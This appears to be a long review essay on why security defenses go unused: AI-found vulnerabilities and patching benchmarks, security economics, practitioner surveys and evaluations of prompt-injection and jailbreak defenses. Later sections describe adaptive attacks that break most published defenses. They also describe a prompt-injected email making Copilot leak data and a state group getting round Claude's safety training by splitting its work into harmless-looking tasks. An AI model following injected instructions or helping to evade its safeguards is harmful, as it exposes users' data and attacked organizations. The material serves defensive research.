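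VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. But most of those findings are candidates that no person has checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck also treats the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to over 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does in its models.

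Neither count shows whether maintainers are too slow or the reports aren't good enough. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside security firm checking them first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. The counts also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix privately in their own products, and a patch protects users only after they install it.

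Checking reported flaws takes up much of the available time even before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service, described in *OSS Scanner*, sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

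KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it and includes evidence with each report. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. These figures are self-reported and cover only 15 pieces of software, but they suggest that maintainers can act on many more reports if someone else checks them first.

The same gap appears in much larger public records. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, found 2.3 times as many publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025. Yet in a large disclosure program they examined, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days, as it had every year since 2016. If repair takes equally long but reports arrive faster, the backlog grows in proportion:

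unfixed flaws ≈ new flaws per day × average days to fix

With 10 new flaws a day and an average of 100 days to fix each one, about 1,000 are open at any time. With 23 a day, the number rises to 2,300. It isn't clear how much of the increase comes from AI, because only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder.

### Whether AI makes the work cheaper

AI might also reduce the work of adapting, deploying and maintaining defenses. Ciocarlie and colleagues argue that many good defensive ideas have gone unused because of five obstacles:

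- The work takes more human effort than the result is worth.
- The defense has to respond faster than people can.
- Too few people have the necessary expertise.
- A solution for one system doesn't carry over to the next.
- The problem is too complex.

They argue that AI agents could help with all five. Agents can read code and ordinary language, process large amounts of material, and work without getting tired. Experts would have to build and test an agent for a task only once and could then copy it to many systems. For SELinux, an agent could watch what a company's programs normally do and write a policy to match.

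Ciocarlie and colleagues apply this argument to 16 cases, but most of them describe what agents could do and don't report trials. One case is translating C into Rust. Existing automatic translators often produce "unsafe" Rust, which turns off some of the language's checks and so keeps the problems that the translation should remove. They suggest that agents could write proper Rust under expert supervision, but give no success rate or cost. Translating only part of a program could also create the gap that Jacobs and colleagues describe, even with a good translator.

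Another case is machine-checked verification, which uses software to prove that a program or protocol meets a precise specification. Experts have done this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and TLS 1.3, which protects web connections. Most standards exist only in ordinary language, and few people can translate them into a form a proof tool accepts. An agent could draft the translation, but someone would still have to review it, because the proof tool can't check whether the specification matches the standard's intended meaning.

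### How well AI agents patch software

There is much more evidence on patching. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They had found that about 25% of agents' patches in an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which the models had probably seen in training. To prevent this, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions running when the program crashed.

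A patch counted as correct only if it stopped the original crash and related ones, and left the program's normal behavior unchanged.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, built for a patching competition | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
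| RoboDuck, built for the same competition | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Agents often fix a bug's symptom instead of its cause. In an example from the older benchmark, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, passed some arguments to functions in the wrong form. An agent added a check where the program crashed. That stopped the crash, but the compiler kept producing the bad arguments, and other functions could still misread them.

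The test cost about $6,500, or roughly $2.80 per attempt. For $280, a team could have the best agent try to patch 100 such flaws and get about 97 patches that stop the original crash, but about 38 of these would be wrong. If an engineer needed an hour to check each patch, finding the wrong ones would take about two and a half weeks and cost far more than the agent. Spending more on the agent wouldn't help much, because raising the limit for each flaw from $5 to as much as $25 barely improved the results.

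Better tests can reduce the review work. *Vul4Py* (2026) covers 100 flaws in Python programs and tests whether each patch stops a working attack and preserves the program's normal behavior. Of the best agent's 43 patches that passed, 41 were correct, so an engineer would have had only two bad patches to find. However, someone first had to write both kinds of test. The agents also cost 26 to 150 times as much per flaw as asking a model once for a patch, though a single request rarely worked.

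Agents can be even cheaper on other benchmarks. *VulnResolver* (2026) reports resolving 75.0% of its benchmark's issues at about $0.07 each. These results can't be compared directly with those of the agents in PatchBench, because the benchmarks contain different flaws and check patches differently.

Complex flaws are still difficult for AI models to patch. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that engineers who know the code well need to oversee the work. The six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, so the results don't show how well models patch ordinary ones, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

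Results from real use look much better. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes and checks patches for partner organizations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. An earlier study of 4,080 security fixes found that about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, but that figure measures something different from the withdrawal rate. People withdraw a patch when they notice a problem, and a patch that hides a crash without fixing its cause can go unnoticed for a long time. Lbath and colleagues consider patching and checking patches the least measured part of AI security work.

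AI can do some of the checking too. On one benchmark, an AI judge's verdicts matched those of a careful human reviewer about 85% of the time. A team could use such a judge to decide which patches to examine first, but installing security patches based only on its verdicts would be risky.

How much time AI saves therefore depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose that half of the 80 engineer-weeks of maintenance in the earlier example goes into writing code and the other half into testing and review. If AI did all the writing, 40 weeks would remain. If its code took 25% longer to test and review than a colleague's, 50 weeks would remain. That would still save 30 weeks, but the team would need engineers who understand the defense as long as it is in use.

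## Who pays for a defense and who decides

The company best placed to pay for building and maintaining a defense may lose little when an attack succeeds. Suppose a chip maker could add a defense to a million processors for $3 each. Without it, attacks will cost customers $10 million, of which the chip maker will have to refund $1 million. The defense would prevent all $10 million in losses, but the chip maker would spend $3 million to save only $1 million. Economists call the other $9 million an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

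The chip maker could raise its price by $3 to cover the defense, and customers who understood the risk would pay it. But most customers can't tell a well-defended processor from a poorly defended one, so a rival that leaves the defense out can charge less and win the sale. This can keep a defense out of use even when it is effective, cheap and ready to install.

### Losses that fall on someone else

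Anderson and Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. In one of their examples, a US bank had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure, which left the customer with the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore blame moral hazard, which makes people careless when they don't bear the losses from their mistakes. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they had less reason to be careful. The two countries may have differed in other ways too, but the example shows that a large security budget doesn't guarantee good protection.

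Users also neglect losses that fall on others. In 2000, the economist Hal Varian noted that a typical virus used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. People might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to protect Microsoft.

Poor information makes this worse. In an example by the economist George Akerlof, a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1,500. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Buyers of software and processors have the same problem, because they can look up a product's speed but not its resistance to undiscovered attacks, which the seller often doesn't know either.

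Some defenses are also worth little to a company until many others adopt them, so companies wait for each other to start. Anderson and Moore cite SSH, which protects remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, as exceptions. Both spread because a company could use them internally and benefit right away, which few companies could do with CHERI.

A company trying to make its platform dominant needs outside developers to build for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore say such companies commonly ignore security until they have captured the market. They were writing about products like operating systems, but the same pressure may be one reason AI agent products have been slow to adopt trust labels, which make extra work for tool developers.

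### Chip makers, cloud companies and users

*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) applies this reasoning to chips and argues that four groups should share the burden of security. Vendors should sell safe products, and users should install patches and accept some slowdown. Authorities, whether governments or industry bodies, should make vendors and users do their part. Attackers should face defenses that make attacks as expensive as possible. Hastings believes that hardware stays insecure because each group tries to avoid its share of the burden.

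Spectre is the clearest case. Customers can compare the speed of two processors but can't judge a Spectre defense, so a company that adds one and slows its processors may lose sales. Hastings compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, which made-up profits can illustrate:

| | Company B adds the defense | Company B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Company A adds the defense | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 5, B earns 15 |
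| Company A leaves it out | A earns 15, B earns 5 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

A earns more by leaving the defense out whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both leave it out and earn 9 each, when they could have earned 11 each by including it. A common rule would solve the problem, but Hastings notes that processor makers have no body that could impose one.

This comparison works only if the companies themselves lose money when neither adds the defense. If customers bear the whole loss, the companies have nothing to gain from an agreement, and customers need a say in the decision. Hastings thinks customer influence helped with Rowhammer, because the memory industry's standards body includes large buyers of memory.

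Meltdown shows that the market can sometimes fix a problem without an authority. The flaw affected Intel's PC and server processors but not those of its main rival, AMD, and newspapers around the world covered it. Customers could therefore choose a safer product, and Intel announced processors with a built-in fix in late 2018. In the meantime, operating-system developers had to patch a flaw they hadn't caused, and users' machines ran slower. Publicity can also come late. Hastings reports that Intel knew about a later group of related flaws for more than a year before the public did, whereas software companies typically have 90 days or less before a flaw is disclosed.

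Hastings claims that a lack of technical solutions isn't why hardware security problems persist, but also says that nobody had found a real solution to Spectre. The second statement has held up better, given how much the best-known designs slowed Kvalsvik's test processor five years later. An industry agreement can protect the first company to adopt a defense from losing sales, but it doesn't reduce how much the defense slows the processor.

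Cloud companies have stronger incentives than most buyers to secure their hardware, because they lose customers if one renter can read another's data. They also buy enough hardware to test it and demand changes. This may be why Google paid for the test boards that researchers used to break DDR5's protections, and why Microsoft built a Rowhammer defense into its own chip. But cloud companies decide which defenses their customers can use. Some people who rent graphics cards can't turn on error correction, even though they are the ones harmed if an attack corrupts their model.

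Hastings also accuses users of free riding when they skip a patch that slows their computer and rely on others to install it. This argument fits botnets well, since infected computers mostly harm other people. It fits Meltdown less well, because a person who skips that patch mainly endangers their own data.

### What people who build models say

Inside a company, the decision to defend a model often falls to people who have never thought about attacks on it. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and others who work with machine learning about attacks such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model theft. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about such attacks, and only one had put a defense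 in place.

Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. One participant had earned security certificates only to reassure large clients. Three had come across attacks on models at university, but none of them could describe a specific defense. Research papers didn't help much, because participants found them hard to understand and harder to apply. One participant guessed that only one in ten practitioners could read them.

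Few participants could judge their own risk. Only one had proactively tested a model for these attacks, and none monitored their models for them. Some tried to break their models with strange inputs, but such tests mostly find ordinary mistakes. Others misunderstood the threat. An attacker can sometimes use adversarial examples just by sending inputs to a model and reading its answers. One participant's company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, yet this participant thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers.

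Responsibility was unclear as well. Different participants assigned it to the security team, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. Teams also worked separately. Poisoned data enters during collection, but a different team may train the model, and the damage appears only once the model is in use. Several data scientists didn't know how their data had been gathered or checked.

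Even participants who liked the idea of a defense had other priorities. Projects were too short to leave time for one, and a participant who worked on military intelligence estimated that a team of specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Some would accept a less accurate model if an attack could ruin the project, but others refused any loss of accuracy, especially in finance, where each error costs money.

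Some of this evidence supports the translation claim. None of the participants knew of a ready-made tool, although some existed. Many said they would use a defense that came with a library or cloud service they already had, so a few maintainers could reach thousands of developers. But a convenient tool won't help if developers believe nobody will attack them.

The study's Upwork freelancers may differ from employees of large technology companies, and 21 interviews are enough to establish that an obstacle exists but not to estimate how common it is. The interviews also took place before most of today's language-model products existed. Several participants built sales or financial forecasts from internal data, which outsiders may have had little chance to attack, so leaving those models undefended may have been reasonable. The participant in military intelligence, by contrast, said the team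 saw such attacks all the time and took them seriously.

Larger surveys suggest that the threat a company faces matters at least as much as what its staff know. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Biggio, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defenses an organization used depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that the six most-studied kinds of attack were all possible in practice. But researchers often assumed that attackers could change a large share of the training data or send far more queries than companies allow. Some published defenses may therefore go unused because they protect against attackers with unrealistic access. Respondents' knowledge of AI security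 also made no difference to how exposed their systems were, so better training for practitioners might not change much alone.

### Safeguards that security staff recommend but don't use

Security specialists know far more about attacks than most of Mink and colleagues' participants did, but they too leave many safeguards unused. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks, and all had used language models.

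| Safeguard | What participants recommended | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Having the model look up relevant documents before it answers | Almost all mentioned it | One reported using it |
| Training the model further on the organization's own data | Proposed as a remedy for many risks | None had done it |
| Running models on the organization's own machines | Almost all said it would easily prevent data leaks | 19 used commercial cloud models at work |
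| Having a person check the model's output | Most recommended it | Standard practice, though a few admitted skipping checks |

Participants said they lacked the data, money or expertise to train models themselves. They mostly adopted safeguards that resembled what they already did, such as having a second person review a decision or keeping each customer's data separate. Written rules were less effective. One security chief said employees forwarded company data to their private email so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

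Many participants felt competition left them little choice but to adopt language models before solving these problems. They also didn't know who would be responsible for a model's mistake. One listed the analyst, the manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. *SoK*, the review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes the same confusion in a scenario where a power-grid operator follows bad advice from a vendor's AI assistant.

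These safeguards mostly address errors, overreliance and data leaks, so the interviews provide little evidence about defenses against deliberate attacks on models. Most participants worked in Western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer. Still, the results make ignorance a less convincing explanation for unused safeguards. Participants knew the risks and could name a remedy, but many lacked the resources to apply it or found a cloud service easier.

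### When leaving a defense out makes sense

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies are right not to make their models robust. Their reasoning starts with a comparison of errors. Assume that every attack fools an ordinary model, while a robust model handles attacks as well as any other input but is slightly less accurate overall. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when:

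accuracy lost = ordinary model's accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets all 100 attacks and 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, for a total of 595 errors, the same number as a robust model with 94.05% accuracy.

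An error caused by an attacker can cost much more than an ordinary one. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not one that a criminal has already moved abroad. If an attack error costs k times as much and p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the acceptable loss becomes:

accuracy lost = k × p × ordinary accuracy ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack errors cost the same | Cost 10 times as much | Cost 100 times as much |
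|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.94 points |

Robustness is therefore a poor investment when attacks are rare, unless each one does enormous damage. The formula overstates the value of robust models, because it assumes they work perfectly against attacks and leaves out the extra cost of training them.

Raff and colleagues also recommend simpler controls. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label to detect later changes to either. It can require people to register with a credit card before they use a model, and have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. It can also retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working.

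Raff and colleagues tested their argument on eight attacks that others had described as practical or real-world. In one, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages by training their own model on its answers. Copying the full service would have meant repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so Raff and colleagues conclude that a thief might as well build a new one. That argument is weaker for today's leading language models, which cost far more to train than a translation service.

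Researchers fooled Cylance, an antivirus program that uses machine learning, by adding text from harmless files to malicious ones. Customers run the program on their own computers, so an attacker can study it for as long as necessary. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable defenses in this case. The same reasoning applies to the AI models that companies ship inside phone apps, which attackers can also study at length.

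Experience with a large product supports the case for simpler controls. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined AI systems with millions of users, with full access to the systems. They found that crude attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from ordinary code that combined several models' answers, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system, so cutting off a user after several suspicious inputs could help.

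### How AI agents change the calculation

Raff and colleagues wrote before companies widely connected language models to their email and files. Prompt injection makes attacks on these systems more likely and more harmful. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a prompt injection in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so the case shows that such an attack was possible but not how often attackers try it.

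Real attackers have also bypassed the safety training of language models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The group split its work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be testing defenses. Most of the harm fell on the organizations under attack, not on Anthropic, the same externality Varian described for viruses.

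These incidents weaken the argument that attacks are too rare to matter, at least for agents that read outside data and for models that can help with serious crimes. They don't show that a company needs a robust model for its sales forecasts. They also weaken the argument for simpler controls much less. One of Thurner and colleagues' participants, whose job was to test defenses by attacking them, found a badly configured Copilot that revealed every employee's salary, which ordinary access permissions would have prevented.

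Most companies also don't know how often attackers target their models, because they don't look. They could check a random sample of inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. A company that found none could be fairly confident that attacks were rarer than that, provided its experts could recognize one. But if an attack error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, a rate of one in 1,000 would still justify losing up to 8.6 points of accuracy for a defense. So a company with a lot to lose would have to check many more inputs before concluding that it doesn't need one.

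### Funding the transition from research to practice

Governments can pay for turning a research prototype into a product, work that neither universities nor companies have much reason to fund. Researchers get more credit for a new paper than for a reliable installer, while companies hesitate to invest in something no customer has tried. In 2013, Douglas Maughan of the US Department of Homeland Security and three colleagues at the research institute SRI International called this gap a "valley of death". Programs meant to close it can pay for independent testing and trials with early users.

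Products that came out of such a program don't prove that it worked, because companies might have developed some of them anyway. A better test would compare projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, and check several years later which defenses were still running.

Funding works best when the main obstacle is a one-time cost. It could pay the maintainers of a popular machine-learning library to add the defenses that Mink and colleagues' participants wanted, or persuade the first few organizations to adopt a defense that becomes useful only once others have it. But funding doesn't change who bears the loss from an attack. A chip maker that saves money by leaving a defense out will still leave it out when a better prototype exists.

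### Buyers' requirements and the law

Large buyers can change that by refusing to buy products without a particular defense. They can also afford to test what they buy, which makes it harder for sellers to pass off bad products as good ones. Banks have done this with PIN terminals, using standards that set a minimum cost for breaking into one. But buyers have to know what to ask for. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered protection against attacks on models, and their participant in military intelligence said that even defense clients often didn't ask for that protection.

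Certificates can also mislead. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large company. Dishonest businesses had more reason to buy a certificate, and the certifier apparently did too little to keep them out.

Lawmakers could make vendors pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products. Anderson and Moore say liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, but they doubt that a company like Microsoft could get insurance if it were liable for all the damage. One flaw can affect millions of a vendor's customers at once, whereas insurers rely on most policyholders not making a claim in the same year.

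The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on December 10, 2024, imposes specific duties on manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers will have to meet security requirements when they design, develop and maintain a product. Some important products may need an outside assessment, and national authorities will enforce the rules. The main obligations don't apply until December 11, 2027.

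As of December 2026, manufacturers only have to report problems, a duty that began on September 11. Until then, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*, companies' disclosure of flaws had been mainly voluntary. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
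|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The reports go to ENISA and to national teams that respond to security incidents. This gives authorities much better information, but it does little to help someone choose between two products in a shop. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, won't help that person much either. Every product the Act covers will need the mark, so the requirement can keep the worst products off the market, but buyers can't use the mark to tell which of the rest is safest.

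The deadlines also start only when a manufacturer learns of an attack, so a company that never looks for attacks has less to report. The 2027 rules should reduce this problem because they require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities after a product goes on sale. However, an AI service that runs entirely on its maker's servers can fall outside the Act, which applies to products.

Many companies may not be ready for the Act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it. Greenbone sells security software and so has an interest in stressing the problem, but it didn't conduct the survey. A manufacturer that hasn't heard of the Act won't add a defense because of it, at least until a customer or regulator asks.

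## Are there enough defenses that work?

A law or a large buyer can make a company install a defense, but that protects people only if the defense stops real attackers. The translation claim assumes that researchers have already found enough defenses that do. Since 2017, other researchers have repeatedly tested defenses against attacks on AI models, and most have failed.

### Why old attacks make a poor test

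The easiest way to test a defense is to run it against a fixed list of known attacks. Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 known attack prompts and then blocks 198 of another 200 from the same collection. Its attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through, is 1%. But a real attacker whose prompt fails will write another one, and the test doesn't measure how many tries it would take to get past the filter.

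Adaptive attacks are a better test because they are designed to defeat the specific defense being tested. Even then, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. A failed attack therefore shows only that this particular attack failed.

The number of attempts also matters, because the success rate for a single attempt can badly understate the risk from a patient attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive automated attacker. Prompt injections against the model as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had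 the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The measured rate is lower, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

A fixed list of attacks can also be too easy a test because the attacks were developed against weaker models. The US standards agency NIST reports that in a large public competition, attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way around.

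### Image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses against adversarial examples, all accepted at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and all meant to work even if the attacker had full access to the model. Seven made it hard to calculate the gradient, which attackers use to find changes that will fool a model. This stopped the standard attack tools, but images that could fool the models still existed. With better tools, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

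The other two used adversarial training. The better one performed as claimed in an adaptive test. But the model it protected labeled only 47% of attacked images correctly, even though the attacker could change each color value by no more than about 8 of its 256 brightness levels.

In 2017 almost no papers on these defenses included adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got around all 13 defenses they selected, most of which added no robustness. The developers had often reused an attack designed for someone else's defense instead of designing their own. The result shows that a developer's own adaptive test isn't enough, though it doesn't prove that every defense of the period was broken, because the 13 were chosen to cover a variety of ideas. Developers who break their own defense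 have nothing to publish, so they have little reason to try as hard as an outsider would.

### Language models

Research on language models repeated much of this history. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in early 2025 Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defenses against prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The paper's attacks bypassed all 12, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

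| Kind of defense | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that tells the model which text to trust | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that successfully turned either defense into a product because of those results would still have gained little protection from determined attackers.

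More than 500 people took part in a competition to attack some of the defenses. Collectively, they succeeded on every task in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded on 69%.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes access to the detector's scores, and they did not try to measure how much effort each break took. The results therefore don't mean that a casual attacker would succeed 90% of the time. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

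A weaker attacker can make the same defenses look better. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against a group of defenses that included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap has more than one cause. Any adaptive test shows only the minimum that attackers can achieve, because a better attacker could succeed more often.

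In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) tested defenses for AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. They tried 11 setups on agents that read a page's code and 10 on agents that see only screenshots. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent.

Most of these defenses barely worked even before the attacker adapted. With no defense, the original attacks succeeded 89% of the time against the first kind of agent and 92% against the second. Adaptation made the most difference against SnapGuard, a detector that had cut the success rate on the first kind of agent to 15.9%. After the attacker adapted, the rate rose to 80.6%.

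Training another detector on the attack pages reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other, which would make the detector unusable. The test used the original attack pages, so an attacker who adapted to the new detector might still get past it.

### Better models, better attackers

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, those attacks were developed against other models, so this is closer to testing a fixed list of attacks than to letting attackers adapt to the new models.

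Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used AI models as adaptive attackers on 100 new tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
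| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon seemed perfectly robust until an equally capable attacker targeted it. A defense that passes an adaptive test this year may therefore fail next year, even if it hasn't changed, because attackers will have better models.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that run outside the model, and the attacker only had to trigger an unrelated action, which was usually harmless. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to send someone's passwords to a stranger. But the results show that training the model is not enough by itself, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defense.

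### Defenses that held up

A mathematical guarantee is the best defense against adaptive attacks, because no attacker can get around a correct proof whose assumptions hold. Randomized smoothing gives image classifiers such a guarantee for changes up to a certain size, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this limit is typically smaller than changes people can't see. An attacker can therefore exceed the limit and still produce an image that looks normal.

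For AI agents, the more promising guarantees cover what the agent can do. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious text. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, so ordinary software around it has to separate them.

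CaMeL and FIDES work this way, and CaMeL's results are encouraging. Its developers reported no successful injections within its threat model, and its task completion rate was only 7 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. However, CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens.

But most of the evidence for such designs comes from fixed attacks, which the 12 broken defenses had also done well against. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defense did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one handwritten type of attack. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to break but doesn't establish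 that they are.

Two other tests had similar results. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proven limit on which actions the system may take with an unproven defense against misleading text. In its tests, no adaptive attacker authorized an action, but some changed what the model wrote, for example by getting it to produce a haiku. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine setups and more than 20,000 attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that held used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

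These defenses work because each has a narrow task. Software can check whether an answer contains a particular password or whether an agent is allowed to send money, but it can't as easily check whether a summary is misleading or whether a chemistry answer would help someone build a weapon. Effective defenses therefore exist for some of the harm from prompt injection, but there is much less reason to think they exist for jailbreaks.

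Thousands of attempts by strangers in a public competition are harder to dismiss than a developer's own test. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people broke all 50 agents they attacked. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the rate at about one violation every 25 chats.

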